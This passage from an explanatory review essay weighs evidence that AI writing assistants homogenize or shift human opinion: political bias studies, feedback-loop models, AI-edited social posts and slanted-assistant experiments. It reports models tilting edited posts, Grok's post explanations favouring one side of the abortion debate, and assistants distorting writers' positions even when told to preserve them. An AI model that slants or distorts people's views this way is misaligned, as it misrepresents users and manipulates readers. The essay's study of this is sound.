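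Editors presumably invite contributors who will say different things, so the human figures are probably higher than they would be for the general public, who might repeat one another much more. But the gap in main arguments is so large that this selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Where the models stand politically

Shared arguments could also shift average opinion if they all favour the same side. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, looked for this kind of bias before the Swedish election of September 2026. They gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, on each of 107 policy proposals. Each task had neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions, making 148,302 requests. Another model sorted the texts into categories, which the researchers converted to a scale from −2 (entirely against the proposal)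 to 2 (entirely in favour).

On the neutral tasks, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions, although their makers are American, Chinese and French. Switching between these models would therefore add little variety. ChatGPT's model wrote balanced texts more often than the others, and Grok differed most, especially on migration, crime and gender. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok averaged −0.46 and the other five averaged 0.83.

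Bruinsma and colleagues compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties and found that no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as evidence of moderation, which goes somewhat beyond the data. Each party's position on an issue was −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The actual average distances ranged from 1.45 to 1.92.

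The wording of the tasks may also have made the models look moderate. No model wrote mainly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals, and one of the study's examples of a neutral task is to write an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A model that wrote in favour of every proposal, from left and right, would look moderate on average. What counts as moderate also depends on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American study, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

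The models mostly argued for the side a task specified. When asked to oppose a proposal, they did so at least 97% of the time, and when asked to support one, at least 83% of the time. Partisans can therefore still get partisan text, and any narrowing towards the middle would come mainly from people who do not specify a side.

### Models that learn from their users

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that models are making people more alike in how they write, which perspectives they take and how they reason. Models learn to predict the next word, so they favour whatever is common in their training text, which over-represents rich English-speaking countries. People pick up these patterns, and later models learn from what they write. Sourati says in Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more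 alike* that even people who avoid AI may conform to those around them who use it.

A later stage of training, in which developers reward the kinds of answers people prefer, is a more likely cause of the narrowing than prediction alone. A model that exactly reproduced the frequencies in its training text would express a view held by 5% of writers 5% of the time. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which rewarding preferred answers made text less varied. Kim and colleagues found a possible reason when they tested six automatic graders, including two trained on human preferences. All six tended to favour essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones.

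Some of the research that Sourati and colleagues review shows that people's writing and ideas become more alike when they use AI. In one experiment, AI suggestions made Indians' essays on subjects such as food more like Americans' essays. In another, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT each had more ideas, but the ideas varied less from person to person. Both experiments measured what people produced while using the tool, and Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tracked how long-term use affects people's thinking.

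*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of the feedback loop between AI and people. In this model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy observations. They tell an AI what they believe, the AI combines their beliefs, and they treat its answer as independent evidence. But the answer already includes their own opinion, so they count it twice and become more confident. The AI then learns from these more confident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

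The outcome depends on

number of people × AI's trust in people × people's trust in AI

where a trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means dividing it by ten. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the true value. If it is more than 1, everyone becomes ever more certain of a false one.

In a simplified example, 100 people each have one unit of evidence, and trust between them and the AI is 0.05 in both directions, so the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25. The AI gathers 100 × 0.05 = 5 units, and each person adds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to their own, for a total of 1.25. Further rounds add less and less, and each person's total settles at 1.33. If trust is 0.2, the product is 4, and each person's apparent evidence grows from 1 to 5, then 21, then 85, although nobody has learned anything new. New observations cannot keep up with this growth,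 so early errors become permanent.

This would be convergence in the strict sense, with everyone agreeing on the wrong answer. It requires people to keep forgetting where the AI's answers come from, and the AI to have little information of its own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and independent sources of knowledge work against it. They also ran simulations in which 100 agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarised the agents' own opinions. On all four topics, the agents' opinions clustered near one end of the scale. But a language model played every agent and was told how far to trust the authority, so the simulations are weak evidence about people.

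Qiu and colleagues analysed about 840,000 conversations from a website that gave 167,062 people access to GPT models over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, a less capable model. The variety of concepts overall fell in messages to both models.

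The loop should be strongest when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three of these updates. Qiu and colleagues checked whether a change in the mix of users had caused this by following the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

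Even a clear decline would be hard to interpret, because the concepts in a message show what someone asked about, not what they believe. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate may use the same concepts. Wright and colleagues' results also fit poorly with a strong loop. Such a loop should make the models' answers less varied from one generation to the next, but the answers have mostly become more varied.

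### AI that rewrites what people say to each other

AI also edits messages between people. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added such editing to Friedkin and Johnsen's model, the AI acted like an extra contact whom everyone listens to and who never changes position. If everyone gives the same weight *a* to what they read and people influence one another equally, the average opinion eventually shifts by

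initial tilt × *a* / (1 − *a* × *m*)

where the initial tilt is the average change that the AI would make to people's first opinions, and *m* is the share of the writer's own opinion that survives editing. This explains the near-tripling in the earlier example, where *m* was 0.9 and *a* was 0.8. If *a* is 0.5, the final shift is only 0.9 times the initial tilt, so the network no longer amplifies it.

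Tsirtsis and colleagues concentrate on the average opinion, but their rule also has consequences for the spread of opinions. If everyone listens equally to everyone, the AI moves all opinions by the same amount, so the distances between them are the same as they would be without it. If people listen only to their own camp, the AI brings the camps closer together. For example, two camps at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale would stay there without the AI. If the AI pulls posts towards 80, with an *a* of 0.8 and an *m* of 0.9, both camps move towards its position and settle at about 44 and 73, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 29.

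The researchers also simulated the process on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom they assumed to use AI. The average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the initial tilt, but the users' opinions and reactions were simulated. Tsirtsis and colleagues did directly observe that models tilt the posts they edit. A model's stated opinion doesn't reliably predict this tilt. On atheism, for instance, the models' stated opinions were favourable, but their edits tended to shift posts in the opposite direction.

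A company can also bias its model's answers, deliberately or not. X has a feature that asks Grok to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the feature's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok supported the post in 35% of its claims about pro-choice posts, but in most of its claims about pro-life posts. An instruction calling for "challenging mainstream narratives" accounted for much of the difference. When the researchers removed it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

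### From similar wording to similar beliefs

The case for convergence depends on people coming to believe what AI helps them write. Experiments with writing assistants support the idea that they do, at least in the short term. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment about social media, people with a one-sided assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* summarises two newer experiments, in which 2,582 people wrote about important social issues and those who used a biased assistant afterwards expressed attitudes closer to its position. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*,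 so the effect is not limited to subjects people hardly care about.

But the researchers had made these assistants lean one way. The experiments therefore show that a slanted assistant can shift opinions, but not that opinions converge when everyone uses an assistant that repeats the same few arguments for whichever side they are on. In Mäs and Flache's argument model, where people base their opinions on the arguments they have in mind, the result would depend on which arguments disappeared. If one side lost more of its arguments, average opinion would shift towards the other side. If both sides lost their unusual arguments, they might stay as far apart as before. If the lost arguments were mainly those that appeal across party lines, such as a conservative case for a carbon tax, opinions might follow party more closely. None of these studies measured both the arguments people knew and the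 spread of their opinions over time.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of ordinary assistants. It examined how writers appear to others. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and participants could edit the AI version. About 10,000 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing which involved AI.

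AI made the writers seem more alike on 22 of 29 measures, such as how confident they sounded, but it also made their political opinions seem more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. This appears to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that models take strong positions less often than human writers do. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues' models started from a question alone, while these models had somebody's opinion to express. AI could therefore make people sound more alike while making the public seem more divided to readers.

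The writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they edited the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. In follow-up experiments, neither warning them about the distortion nor instructing the model to preserve their position made a detectable difference. Training a second model to select less distorted versions reduced the problem, but writers were then less willing to accept the text.
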